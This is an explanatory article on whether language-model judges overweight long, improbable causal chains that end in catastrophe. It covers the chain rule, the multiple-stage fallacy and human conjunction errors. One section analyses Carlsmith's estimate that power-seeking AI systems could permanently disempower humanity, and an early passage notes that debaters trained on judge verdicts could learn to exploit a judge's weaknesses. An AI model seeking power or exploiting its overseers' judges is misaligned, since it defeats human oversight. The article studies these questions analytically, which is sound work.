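# Do language model judges overweight long causal chains that end in huge impacts?

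## What would it mean for a model judge to overweight a long causal chain?

A model judge is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) that people use to score, rank or choose between texts, answers or debaters. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, define the practice broadly as evaluating "objects, actions, or decisions" against rules, criteria or preferences. People use model judges largely because expert graders are expensive and hard to find in large numbers, and older automatic metrics mostly counted overlapping words.

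Some texts that model judges read contain a causal chain argument, which claims that an action leads to an outcome through a series of steps, all of which must happen. The outcome can be enormous, such as nuclear war or human extinction, while the steps are uncertain. To find out whether model judges give such arguments more weight than they deserve, we first need to define "deserve" and what a judge produces.

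### What a judge produces

A model judge's simplest output is a single score. A sample prompt in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks for a step-by-step analysis and then a whole number from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. In *Debatable Intelligence*, Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues (2025) had 23 models rate 631 debate speeches from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of 15 people per speech. The stronger models ranked the speeches much as people did but gave lower scores. The people had rated how much they agreed that the text was a good opening speech for its side, and the models worked from the same instructions. That statement isn't about probability, so a judge could give a very improbable chain a 5 without misjudging how likely it is.

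A judge can also choose between two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie. Gu and colleagues report that models agree with people more closely on these choices than on scores. Some judges get a reference answer to compare against, but that helps little with speculative arguments, because no one knows the correct answer to a question like whether a budget decision will start a war.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended opposite statements over three turns each. The judge, either a person or a weaker model, then gave a verdict by choosing the statement that seemed correct, along with a confidence from 0 to 100. Safety researchers study debate because these verdicts could serve as a training signal for AI systems too capable for people to check directly. If the judge has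 a consistent weakness, training on its verdicts could reward debaters for exploiting it.

### Where judges meet speculative arguments

American competitive policy debate has a standard format for causal chains. Uniqueness describes how things stand without the plan, the link is what the plan changes, the internal link is the series of steps from that change to the final result, and the impact is that result. Longer chains have more steps in the internal link. In *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system*, Roush, Gonier and colleagues (2025) built DeepDebater, a program that writes its arguments in this format. The team ran 20 simulated debates between DeepDebater and human-written cases, then gave the transcripts to model judges. Gemini awarded DeepDebater 85% of the rounds and Claude 80%. Gemini's written reasons often cited better evidence and thorough line-by-line rebuttal.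 The two judges mostly agreed, but this is only partly reassuring because they may share a weakness.

Research funding raises the same problem. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) write in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* that scoring a proposal partly means estimating "the likelihood of success and the value of that success". They had six open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) score 2,267 British grant applications on a six-point scale. Every model gave higher average scores than the human reviewers. The best model, Gemma 3 27B, had a moderate rank correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' averages. Its scores had a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, against 0.8 for the reviewers, which leaves little room to separate a proposal that is unlikely to succeed from one that is very unlikely to. Funders are trying such tools anyway. Thelwall and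 colleagues describe how the funder La Caixa uses models to pick out proposals unlikely to succeed, with a quick human check, and Stanford Impact Labs' *Responsible AI to Accelerate Research Funding* reports AI-supported decisions on par with those of human reviewers at a tenth of the cost.

Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) report in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that many policymakers and analysts in government have begun to use commercial models to interpret and even score AI legislation. They warn that the outputs vary with the prompt and the model.

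Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) present a formal method of risk assessment in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. They calculate risk as the product of three terms: how often something triggers a sequence of events, the probability that the whole sequence then occurs, and the harm at the end. They estimate each step separately and combine the estimates by simulation. In the companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Claude Sonnet 4.5 plays five cybersecurity experts who break a task into its steps and estimate the risk factors. Ordinary software then combines the estimates. A model that judges debates or proposals usually has no such software, so it reads the entire argument, does any combining internally, and returns one verdict.

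### The subsidy example

Suppose a government plans to cut a subsidy, and a judge reads this argument against the plan. The cut weakens an ally's economy (probability 0.5), the ally's government falls (0.3), the alliance breaks (0.2), a rival attacks (0.1), and someone uses nuclear weapons (0.1). The numbers are invented, but none looks absurd.

Each is a step probability, meaning the probability of that step given that all the earlier steps have happened. The 0.1 for the attack is the chance that the rival attacks once the alliance has already broken, which may be much higher than the chance of an attack today. The compound probability, the probability that every step happens, is the product:

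0.5 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0003

That is 3 chances in 10,000. A judge that averaged the five numbers instead would arrive at 0.24, which is 800 times too high.

The impact is the size of the harm claimed at the end of the chain. Suppose the war would kill 100 million people. The usual way to weigh an uncertain outcome is by its expected value, which is found by multiplying the value of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. The war then counts as 0.0003 × 100 million, or 30,000 expected deaths. Suppose the other side replies that keeping the subsidy takes money from a vaccination programme, with a 90% chance that 10,000 people die, or 9,000 expected deaths. By expected value, the war outweighs the loss of vaccinations by more than three to one, even though it is far less likely.

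A judge that sides with the chain may be doing exactly what expected utility theory recommends. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sums up the theory as choosing the act with the highest expected utility, where utility measures how good or bad an outcome is. (Counting deaths is a crude version of it.) A companion entry calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality but lists unbounded value and risk aversion among the main challenges to it, and philosophers dispute how far to follow the theory when probabilities are tiny and stakes are vast. A judge overweights a chain when it gives the chain more weight than the chain's compound probability and impact together justify, so a preference for the dramatic argument is not enough to show overweighting.

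The figure of 30,000 assumes that the cut creates all of the 0.0003 risk. If the ally's government might fall anyway, part of that risk exists with or without the cut, and the judge should subtract it. Debaters call this issue uniqueness. The right verdict also depends on the question the judge was asked. If the question was which harm is more likely, the harm with a probability of 0.9 is more likely than the one with a probability of 0.0003, and the death tolls are irrelevant.

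The chain's lead also depends on uncertain estimates. Halving the last two step probabilities, from 0.1 to 0.05 each, lowers the compound probability to 0.000075 and expected deaths to 7,500, below the 9,000 on the other side. Few people could say with confidence whether the chance of nuclear use after such an attack is 10% or 5%, yet differences of that size can change the verdict. A judge can therefore reach the wrong verdict by misjudging the compound probability by a factor of four, far less than a factor of 800.

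### Three ways to overweight the chain

A judge can set the step probabilities too high. Suppose it gives the five steps probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. Each is a little too high, and their product is 0.0216, which is 72 times the right answer. The judge has multiplied correctly, and its probabilities are coherent, meaning that they follow the rules of probability. But they are badly calibrated, because events it gives such probabilities happen less often than those probabilities imply. A tester can't detect this kind of inflation from the judge's answers alone and needs outside information, such as how often governments have fallen after comparable downturns. For the final step, nuclear use, the historical record is far too thin to settle the probability.

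A different judge assigns sensible probabilities to the steps but fails to multiply them. This failure is easier to catch because the judge's own numbers conflict. For example, it accepts step probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1, then puts the whole chain at 0.24 or calls it "fairly likely". If the judge gives only a score, a tester can add a step and see how the score changes. Suppose the rival must also learn of the broken alliance in time to act on it, which has a probability of 0.9. The probability of the whole chain should fall from 0.0003 to 0.00027, but a judge that averages would raise its estimate from 0.24 to 0.35, because the new step is more probable than the rest. A likelihood score that stays flat or rises as uncertain steps are added indicates that the judge is not multiplying their probabilities.

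A judge may also ignore probability altogether because the impact is so large. In *Probability Neglect*, the paper that named this tendency in people, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2002) argues that when a risk stirs strong emotions, people focus on the bad outcome and lose sight of how unlikely it is. He cites experiments with electric shocks and arsenic. His explanation relies on emotion and may not carry over to a language model, but a tester can look for the same pattern in a model's choices. If the tester cuts the probability of the last step from 0.1 to 0.01 and leaves the death toll unchanged, expected deaths fall from 30,000 to 3,000. A judge that weighs expected deaths should then switch to the vaccination argument, while one that neglects probability will still choose the nuclear war argument. It might even state the compound probability correctly when asked, but not use it when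 choosing. It is reasonable for a judge to respond to the death toll, since expected deaths rise with it, but the judge should also respond to the probability.

| Judge | Step probabilities | Probability of the whole chain | Expected deaths implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0003 | 30,000 |
| Steps set too high | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.0216 | 2.16 million |
| Steps averaged, not multiplied | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.24 | 24 million |
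| Probability ignored | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.0003 | 30,000, but the verdict follows the 100 million |

All four judges pick the chain over the vaccination argument, so it is almost impossible to tell from one verdict which judge produced it or whether that judge erred. The errors can also combine. A judge that inflates each step and then averages the results will be further off than one that makes only one of these errors.

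### What kind of evidence exists

A direct experiment would give model judges causal chains of different lengths that end in catastrophe, each with known step probabilities, and compare the verdicts with the compound probabilities. No published study appears to have done this. Most of the evidence is indirect and comes from several lines of research on other questions.

Tests of coherence come closest to testing this arithmetic. Theron (2026), in *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens*, had four small open models solve mathematics problems and report two confidences after every step, one for that step and one for everything so far. At the first mistake, the two figures differed on average by less than half a percentage point in all four models. Confidence in the whole also exceeded the product of the step confidences by 0.6 to 9.2 points. These gaps look small because the models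 were more than 95% confident in nearly everything. If a judge did the same with the subsidy chain and reported the last step's probability as that of the whole chain, it would report 0.1, which is more than 300 times too high. However, this extrapolates from models of 7 to 15 billion parameters checking their own mathematics to a judge assessing someone else's political argument.

Other researchers study whether explanations sway judges. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had models judge answers to factual questions. Only 23% of the answers were correct. The small model Qwen3-8B accepted 58% of them when it saw only the answers and 88% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's acceptance rate fell from 43% to 19%. In *C2-Faith* (2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and o4-mini all gave too much credit to chains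 of reasoning with some of the middle steps deleted, which suggests that a judge may also miss steps that an advocate leaves out. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) found that rationales shift both people's and models' ratings of plausibility.

*Truth or Sophistry?* (Shen, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence on the other side. It tested whether ten kinds of fallacy could talk models out of correct factual answers. One was the slippery slope, the textbook name for a chain with unsupported links. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, kept its correct answer through three rounds of slippery-slope argument in about 88% of cases. But this result may not apply to forecasts, such as whether an alliance will break, because nobody knows those answers beforehand and the test counted only questions that the model had already answered correctly.

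A judge may favour a chain for reasons unrelated to its length or its ending, which complicates any of these readings. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) ran twelve tests for bias and found that the median language model judge of 2026 changed about 10 verdicts in 100 beyond what chance would explain.

Two other lines of research are less directly relevant. Psychologists have studied for decades how people judge combinations of events, including the conjunction fallacy, in which people rate "A and B" as more probable than A alone. Experiments on risky choice offer models gambles that trade probability against the size of the prize or loss. These can show whether models neglect low probabilities when the stakes are large, although choosing a gamble is a different task from grading an argument about one.

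## How much should each extra step lower a judge's confidence?

With each new step, a judge should multiply its confidence in the chain so far by the new step probability. Probability theory calls this the chain rule. For three steps:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

Six steps, each with a probability of 0.9, give a compound probability of about 0.53. A seventh step at 0.9 would lower that to 0.48, one at 0.99 would barely change it, and one at 0.1 would cut it to 0.05. The right discount for an extra step therefore depends on how doubtful that step is once the judge has granted all the others, and is not a fixed amount.

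The rule holds whether or not the steps influence one another, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account. Trouble starts when the numbers aren't conditional. An advocate might support each step with a separate statistic, such as how often governments fall in a typical decade. Such numbers don't fix the probability of the whole chain, but they do limit it. The chain can't be more probable than its least probable step. It also fails only if some step fails, so its chance of failing can't exceed the steps' failure probabilities added together:

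1 − (sum of the failure probabilities) ≤ P(every step happens) ≤ smallest single probability

If each of the six steps has an unconditional probability of 0.9, the chain's probability can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.9. It is 0.9 if all the steps fail in the same 10% of cases, and 0.4 if no two steps ever fail in the same case, because the failures then add up to 60% of cases. If the steps are independent, it is again 0.53. When the steps are less probable, the range is often too wide to be useful. If the numbers in the subsidy chain were unconditional, for example, that chain's probability could be anywhere from 0 to 0.1.

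Logicians meet the lower limit when they ask how much doubt a valid argument passes on. Adams and Levine (1975), in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*, define a statement's uncertainty as the probability that it is false. The uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion can't exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties, and if the conclusion needs every premise, it can be as large as that sum. Ten premises at 0.9 therefore guarantee nothing at all, although each looks fairly safe. (These results cover plain factual statements. For premises of the form "if A, then B", Adams and Levine note that products of probabilities can replace the sums, which fits the chain rule.)

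Their remedy is redundancy. In their example, a telephone survey of 1,000 people finds 629 who report being Democrats. Concluding that exactly 629 are Democrats would be rash, since a single wrong report could make that false. The conclusion that at least 600 are Democrats would still be true if 29 of those reports were wrong. A causal chain fails if any of its steps fails, but an outcome that several routes can reach can still happen if one of them fails.

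### Length and commitment

Suppose a government plans to sell its grain reserve. An opponent argues that a drought will then ruin the harvest (0.2), the shortage will set off riots (0.3), and the riots will bring down the government (0.5). The compound probability is 0.03. Now the opponent splits the drought into two steps: the spring rains fail (0.4), and the dry weather lasts until the crop is lost (0.5). The argument has four steps instead of three, but 0.4 × 0.5 is 0.2, so the compound probability is still 0.03. If any such drought has to begin with a dry spring, both versions describe the same events, and a judge that trusts the longer one less is reacting to its length.

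It would be different if the opponent added that the army will side with the rioters. Suppose this has a probability of 0.6 once riots begin, and the government then falls with a probability of 0.7. The two steps together have a probability of 0.42, which is lower than the old step's 0.5 because the new version leaves out cases where the government falls while the army stays loyal. The probability of the whole chain drops from 0.03 to about 0.025. The judge's confidence in it should drop too, since the opponent has committed to a claim that the old argument didn't depend on.

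A short argument can leave out steps it depends on. "Selling the reserve will bring down the government" states one step, but the sale would still have to lead to the government's fall somehow. A judge that finds this step moderately plausible, say 0.3, rates the claim ten times as probable as the three-step version. If riots after a drought are the only route anyone can think of, the judge has rated the short claim too high because it leaves those steps out.

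A tester who adds uncertain steps to see whether a judge's score falls should therefore also try splitting an existing step into smaller ones, which should not change the score. A test that only counts steps could mark a sound judge as wrong.

### The chain, the outcome and the action

The 0.03 in the grain example is the probability that the government falls by one route. A scandal or a lost vote could also bring it down. If the chance that it falls some other way is 0.10, the total is 0.13. A rebuttal that fully refutes the riot step lowers this only to 0.10, so a judge can reject the opponent's chain and still think the outcome fairly likely.

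Neither figure shows uniqueness, or how much of the risk would remain without the sale. Suppose that keeping the reserve would cut the chance of riots after a ruined harvest from 0.3 to 0.05. The probability of the riot route would then be 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.005. With the other routes still at 0.10, the government's chance of falling without the sale would be 0.105, so the sale raises the risk by 0.025.

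The sale may also change the chance that the government falls by other routes. If the proceeds avert a budget crisis and lower that chance from 0.10 to 0.08, the total risk with the sale is 0.11, and the sale adds only 0.005. A slightly larger benefit would make selling the safer choice, even if the opponent had every step probability right. But the sale might also endanger the government in ways the opponent never mentioned, in which case the opponent's argument would understate the risk.

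A judge needs this difference to decide whether to sell, but needs the total if asked only whether the government will fall. Confusing the two can cause an error as large as any from multiplying the steps incorrectly.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, warned in a 2016 Facebook post against listing many stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying the probabilities, and trusting the small number that results. He called this the multiple-stage fallacy. The points above might encourage a judge to commit it by breaking every argument into steps.

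Yudkowsky's main example was a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave each a 50% chance, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed the first four stages and prediction markets put his chances at 74%. At 50% each, the two remaining stages would have implied a 25% chance. Trump won the nomination. One surprise can't refute a 2% forecast, and the markets had months of news that Silver lacked, but the gap between 25% and 74% suggests that Silver's figures for the later stages weren't really conditional on success in the earlier ones.

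A simple example shows how large this mistake can get. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong candidate passes each of six stages with a probability of 0.9, and a weak one with a probability of 0.1. The chance of passing all six is about 27%, because the candidate has a 50% chance of being strong and a strong candidate passes all six about 53% of the time. A forecaster who assigns 0.5 to every stage and multiplies gets only 1.6%. That is too low because passing the first stage is good evidence of strength, which raises the chance of passing the second to 0.82. Passing both raises the chance of passing the third to 0.89.

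Yudkowsky thinks that people make this mistake even when they know the rule, because imagining a success changes their beliefs less than seeing one does. He adds that people overlook other ways of reaching a stage, so they multiply in the probabilities of steps that needn't happen, and that they prefer middling probabilities. If ten steps each deserve 0.95, the chain has a probability of 0.60, but a judge that gives each step only 0.8 will put it at 0.11. A sceptic who wants a low number can get one by listing more stages. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a reference entry on the idea, adds that such lists may sound more persuasive to readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy.

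Yudkowsky called an estimate by Jeff Kaufman an egregious case of the fallacy. Kaufman had broken down the chance that cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) would work. In a reply appended to the post, Kaufman said that his probabilities were conditional, that he had left out other routes because one was much more likely than the rest, and that he would be glad for cryonics to work. He also wanted to see more examples of the method, and whether it had been useful, before anyone called it a fallacy.

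A commenter on the post still accepted part of the criticism. The commenter estimated that Kaufman's figures implied about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a big and successful industry, which would make most of the later failures less likely. It is hard to adjust some 30 probabilities for this kind of information, so even a careful forecaster may adjust too little.

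Dependence between steps can lower a chain's probability as well as raise it. An early disaster may frighten people into preventing the next one, which makes the later step less probable. Multiplying the steps' unconditional probabilities then gives too high an answer. If six steps each have an unconditional probability of 0.9, multiplying gives 0.53, but the chain's actual probability can be as low as 0.4.

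### Carlsmith's estimate and its critics

The best-known dispute over this method concerns AI. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated the chance that power-seeking AI systems will cause an existential catastrophe (the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) by 2070. It split the claim into six premises, each conditional on the ones before it. Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the result much too low. The table compares Carlsmith's numbers with the quick guesses Soares gave for the same premises in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2021).

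| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith | Product so far | Soares | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly capable AI that plans and understands power becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% | 85% | 85% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 100% | 85% |
| Versions that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive ones that will | 40% | 21% | 90% | 77% |
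| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 95% | 73% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% | 95% | 69% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5% | 100% | 69% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for his six premises gives 5.1%, and he suggested adding a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six. Low and high guesses for the premises gave results from about 1% to 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. The results vary this much because changes to the premises compound. Doubling only the two premises at 40% would quadruple the result to about 21%. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

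Soares suspected that Carlsmith's 5% estimate depended largely on the number of premises. Someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" will put each step near 50%, so an argument with n steps will come out near 1 in 2ⁿ. That is 12.5% for three steps and 1.6% for six. Soares pointed out that 5% falls between the two.

Carlsmith anticipated this worry, and his appendix contains a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%. If the longer list had lowered his answer, the shorter one should have produced a higher answer, but it also comes to about 5%. This is a weak test, because he tried to keep his answers consistent and admitted that he was used to thinking in six premises. Soares's guesses came to 77% with three premises and 69% with six. He took the gap as a sign that he too had failed to correct fully for the longer list.

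That gap is 8 points, but the two men were more than 60 points apart, so most of their disagreement must come from something else. In the three-premise version, Soares's probability is 1.3 times Carlsmith's for whether the technology arrives in time, 2.7 times for whether making it safe is much harder, and almost 5 times for whether deployed systems then cause a catastrophe. Soares expected AI to go quickly from harmless to unstoppable, and he expected society to waste any warning it got. Carlsmith thought that a disaster killing 50 million people might lead to research bans and intense international cooperation. Counting premises can't settle which of them is right about that. When someone alleges a multiple-stage fallacy, a judge should check which step probability is too low, and why.

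Carlsmith had also restated his argument as the chance that humanity will be fine, and got about 95%. Soares objected that this version has the same bias. It still treats the failure of any one premise as enough for survival, so guesses near 50% for each premise push the estimate of survival towards 63 in 64. He proposed writing survival as a chain too. For example, it might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the danger seriously. If someone gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which Soares said weren't his own numbers, survival would be only 22.5% likely.

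Together, the two calculations put catastrophe at 5% and survival at 22.5%, which leaves 72.5% of the probability unaccounted for. So at least one of the lists must contain conditions that aren't strictly necessary, or step probabilities that are too low. Carlsmith replied that the survival list contains unnecessary conditions, since humanity might survive even if timelines were short or the research culture were poor. The exercise is still useful to a judge in a debate, because each side can usually write its opponent's outcome as a long list of requirements.

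Carlsmith's broader answer was that some claims do require many things to happen, such as the claim that someone will be struck by lightning while a shark eats them, shortly after they win the lottery. A judge should split that claim into steps and multiply their probabilities. When several steps depend on one hidden factor, Carlsmith would make that factor a separate premise. In the candidate model, this turns six stages into two steps: the candidate is strong (0.5), and a strong candidate passes all six stages (0.53). Multiplying the two probabilities gives the correct 27%, since weak candidates who get lucky add a negligible amount. Carlsmith also warned that an argument with very few premises can hide how many things it requires, as the one-line version of the grain argument does.

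A similar outside estimate gives Carlsmith's 5% only limited support. In the Alignment Newsletter, the researcher Rohin Shah reported putting his own numbers into the premises before looking at Carlsmith's, and getting 3%, which he later revised to about 4%. This is some evidence that Carlsmith's individual guesses weren't eccentric. But Shah used the same list of premises, so if it omits routes to the outcome or leads people to choose middling numbers, his estimate has the same fault.

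How much the omitted routes matter depends on how the conditions for catastrophe combine. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts Carlsmith's model, which requires six conditions together, with a later model by Soares in which any one of several is enough. Five independent routes with a probability of 0.1 each would give a total of 0.41, even though a judge could fairly call each one unlikely. Carlsmith doubted that routes outside his six conditions accounted for anywhere near half of the risk, because he thought almost any story of an AI catastrophe would include most of those conditions.

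### When a mechanism is evidence

A detailed chain can sometimes justify more confidence in an outcome, even though each added claim makes the chain itself less probable. It may show a route to the outcome that the judge had overlooked. If a judge had never considered that selling grain could lead to riots, and the opponent shows that shortages caused riots in similar countries, the judge should raise its estimate that the government will fall, but only by the probability that the new route adds. If the judge had already allowed for riots, a vivid description of them is no reason to raise the estimate.

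When a judge can't check the steps, its only evidence is that somebody made the argument. That should raise its estimate only if an argument this good is more likely to appear when the outcome is really coming. Suppose the judge starts at 1% and such an argument is three times as likely if the outcome is coming. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating on evidence, the estimate should rise to about 3%. In a debate the ratio is probably much closer to one, because a debater has to defend the assigned side and will usually find some chain that leads to war. If the argument is equally likely either way, the estimate should stay at 1%.

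The speaker's position can raise the ratio. In his exchange with Soares, Carlsmith mentions a chief executive who describes a very specific plan for a company's success. The plan may have many steps, but the executive can push for each one and may have chosen them because they looked achievable. The steps are therefore more likely to all succeed than those in a stranger's forecast about the same company.

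Soares adds that when the first one or two stages of a forecast come true, the later stages deserve more confidence than they had at the start. The future usually takes a turn that nobody described, so someone who named those early stages in advance probably understood something. Carlsmith agrees, and notes that even the lightning prediction would deserve a second look if its subject did win the lottery just beforehand. The later steps deserve this extra confidence only if the early ones were both surprising and named ahead of time. A debater who opens a chain with events already in the news hasn't predicted them, so they give the judge no reason to trust the remaining steps more.

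## Do people discount long chains enough?

People usually don't discount long chains enough. When psychologists ask how likely it is that several events will all happen, most people answer too high, and many rate the combination as more likely than one of the events alone. Models learn from human writing, and researchers often check model judges against human ratings, so a reasonable first guess is that model judges might make the same errors. But most of the experiments combined only two events, so we partly have to infer how people judge chains of five or ten steps.

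### Linda and the diplomatic crisis

In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described a woman called Linda to 142 Canadian undergraduates. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared a lot about discrimination, and went on anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked the students whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

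Expertise did not reliably prevent the error. When Tversky and Kahneman placed the two statements in a list of eight, 85% of doctoral students in decision science broke the rule, compared with 89% of beginners. Practising doctors, asked to rank a patient's likely symptoms, ranked a rare symptom as less likely than the same symptom combined with a common one in 91% of cases. Training helped when the comparison was explicit. In a version with a rating scale, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy, compared with 82% of undergraduates.

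The experiment closest to a causal chain argument took place at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most of the 115 participants were professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together, more than three times as high.

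No forecaster saw both statements, so none of them contradicted themselves. Those who read about Poland may have thought a suspension by any route was even more likely than 0.47%. If so, the mistake was made by the group that read only about the suspension and didn't think of Poland. The study doesn't show which group was closer to the truth. Either way, the result is a problem for debates, because a judge may well favour a side that spells out a route to disaster over one that only names a disaster.

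People seem much more likely to rate two events together as more probable than one of them alone when a causal link connects the two. In another of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 58% of students thought it more probable that a randomly chosen man had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age belonged to a different, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%, although each part was as probable as before. Motives have a similar effect. Students who saw the claim that a suspect had killed an employee to keep him from talking to the police ranked it higher, on average, than other students ranked the claim that he had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that an added cause tends to raise the estimate when it explains the outcome well, seems fairly likely in itself, and isn't something the reader would have thought of anyway, which are also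 qualities a good debater looks for in a link.

### More than two events

Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between gambles, one of which depended on a single event and the other on a series of events. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article in *Science* gives the odds for three of them. Most people preferred a bet on drawing seven red marbles in a row from a bag with 90% red marbles, putting each one back, to a bet on drawing one red marble from a bag that was half red. They also preferred that single draw to a bet on getting at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles. The actual chances of winning are:

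- seven red in a row: 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48
- one red in one draw: 0.50
- at least one red in seven draws: 1 − 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.52

People ranked the three gambles exactly backwards. They seem to have stayed too close to the 90% or 10% chance on a single draw, which makes a conjunction (all of the events happen) look too likely and a disjunction (at least one of them happens) look too unlikely. Both mistakes favour a long chain, because a judge who makes them overrates the chance that all seven steps happen and underrates the chance that at least one fails. The bets don't show how big the error is, though, because the gambles are so close in probability that someone who put the chance of drawing seven red marbles at 0.51 would have made the same choice as someone who put it at 0.9.

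In *Evaluation of compound probabilities in sequential choice*, Cohen, Chesnick and Haran (1982) studied situations where success takes a correct choice at every stage, such as picking the right transport for each leg of a journey. They mention earlier experiments suggesting that many people add the chances at the different stages instead of multiplying them. Two stages with a 0.1 chance each would then come to 0.2, when the right answer is 0.01, and a third would raise the total to 0.3. Nobody can do this consistently when the stages are likely to succeed, because two stages at 0.6 already add up to more than 1.

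We have better measurements for pairs of events. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, showed Swiss students marbles from several coloured boxes until they had a fair idea of what each box held. The students then estimated the chance of drawing particular marbles from two boxes at once, and better estimates gave them a better chance of a bonus. Their estimates were on average 0.03 or 0.04 too high for single boxes and 0.17 or 0.18 too high for pairs. Practice made them better at ranking the pairs by likelihood (the correlation with the true probabilities rose from 0.41 to 0.62) but barely reduced the overestimation. In a second experiment, students who could see their own single-box estimates while they judged the pairs were 0.08 too high, compared with 0.20 for students who worked from memory.

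An error of 0.2 on two events might grow, shrink or stay the same on a chain of ten, depending on how people arrive at their estimates. Psychologists disagree about how people do that.

### Why the estimates come out too high

Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is representativeness, meaning that people judge how well a description fits what they know and treat that fit as a measure of probability. Linda resembles a feminist more than a bank teller, and an invasion followed by a diplomatic crisis makes a better story than a crisis alone. If this is right, the number of steps hardly matters. A sixth step raises the estimate if it fits the story and lowers it if it doesn't. The explanation doesn't specify by how much, so we can't use it to predict how far off a judge will be on a chain of a given length.

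Fit and causal links also don't easily explain some later results. *Explaining High Conjunction Fallacy Rates* (Costello and Watts, 2016) cites experiments by Gavanski and Roskos-Ewoldsen, who asked people about the eyes and hair of aliens on imaginary planets. People have no stereotypes of such aliens, but they committed the fallacy as often as in the Linda problem when the parts were equally probable. The fallacy was just as common for mixed statements, such as Linda being a feminist and a man called Bill playing jazz. But in the heart attack problem, asking about one man's heart attack and another man's age halved the error rate, so fit and causal links may still contribute to the fallacy.

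Another explanation is that people average the probabilities of the parts. In the version that Nilsson and colleagues tested, the lower probability counts for more:

estimate = β × (lower probability) + (1 − β) × (higher probability)

With β set at 0.8, the rule gives 0.56 for two events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.8, while the correct answer is 0.40 if the events are independent. The rule predicted estimates better than multiplication did for 18 of the 21 students who worked from memory, but for only 10 of the 20 who could see their earlier estimates. In *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, Carlson and Yates found signs of averaging with "or" as well, since people often rate "A or B" as less likely than one of the two alone.

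Averaging would produce large errors on a long chain. Someone who applied the rule one step at a time to the subsidy chain (0.5, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1) would get about 0.105, which is 350 times the correct 0.0003. Adding a sixth step with a probability of 0.9 would raise the estimate to 0.26. Averaging could also mislead a judge that only has to compare arguments. The students who averaged ranked pairs as well as those who multiplied, but all of those conjunctions had two parts. An averager would rank a chain of ten steps at 0.8 each above a single event at 0.7, although the chain's probability is only 0.11.

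Averaging the probabilities of two events can't fully explain the conjunction fallacy, because an average never exceeds the larger of the two. When Tversky and Kahneman told students about a runner, 48% thought that a fast second half followed by a finish under four minutes was more likely than either one alone. Costello and Watts add that averaging with some random error should produce the fallacy at least half the time, but the rate is below 10% for some pairs of events.

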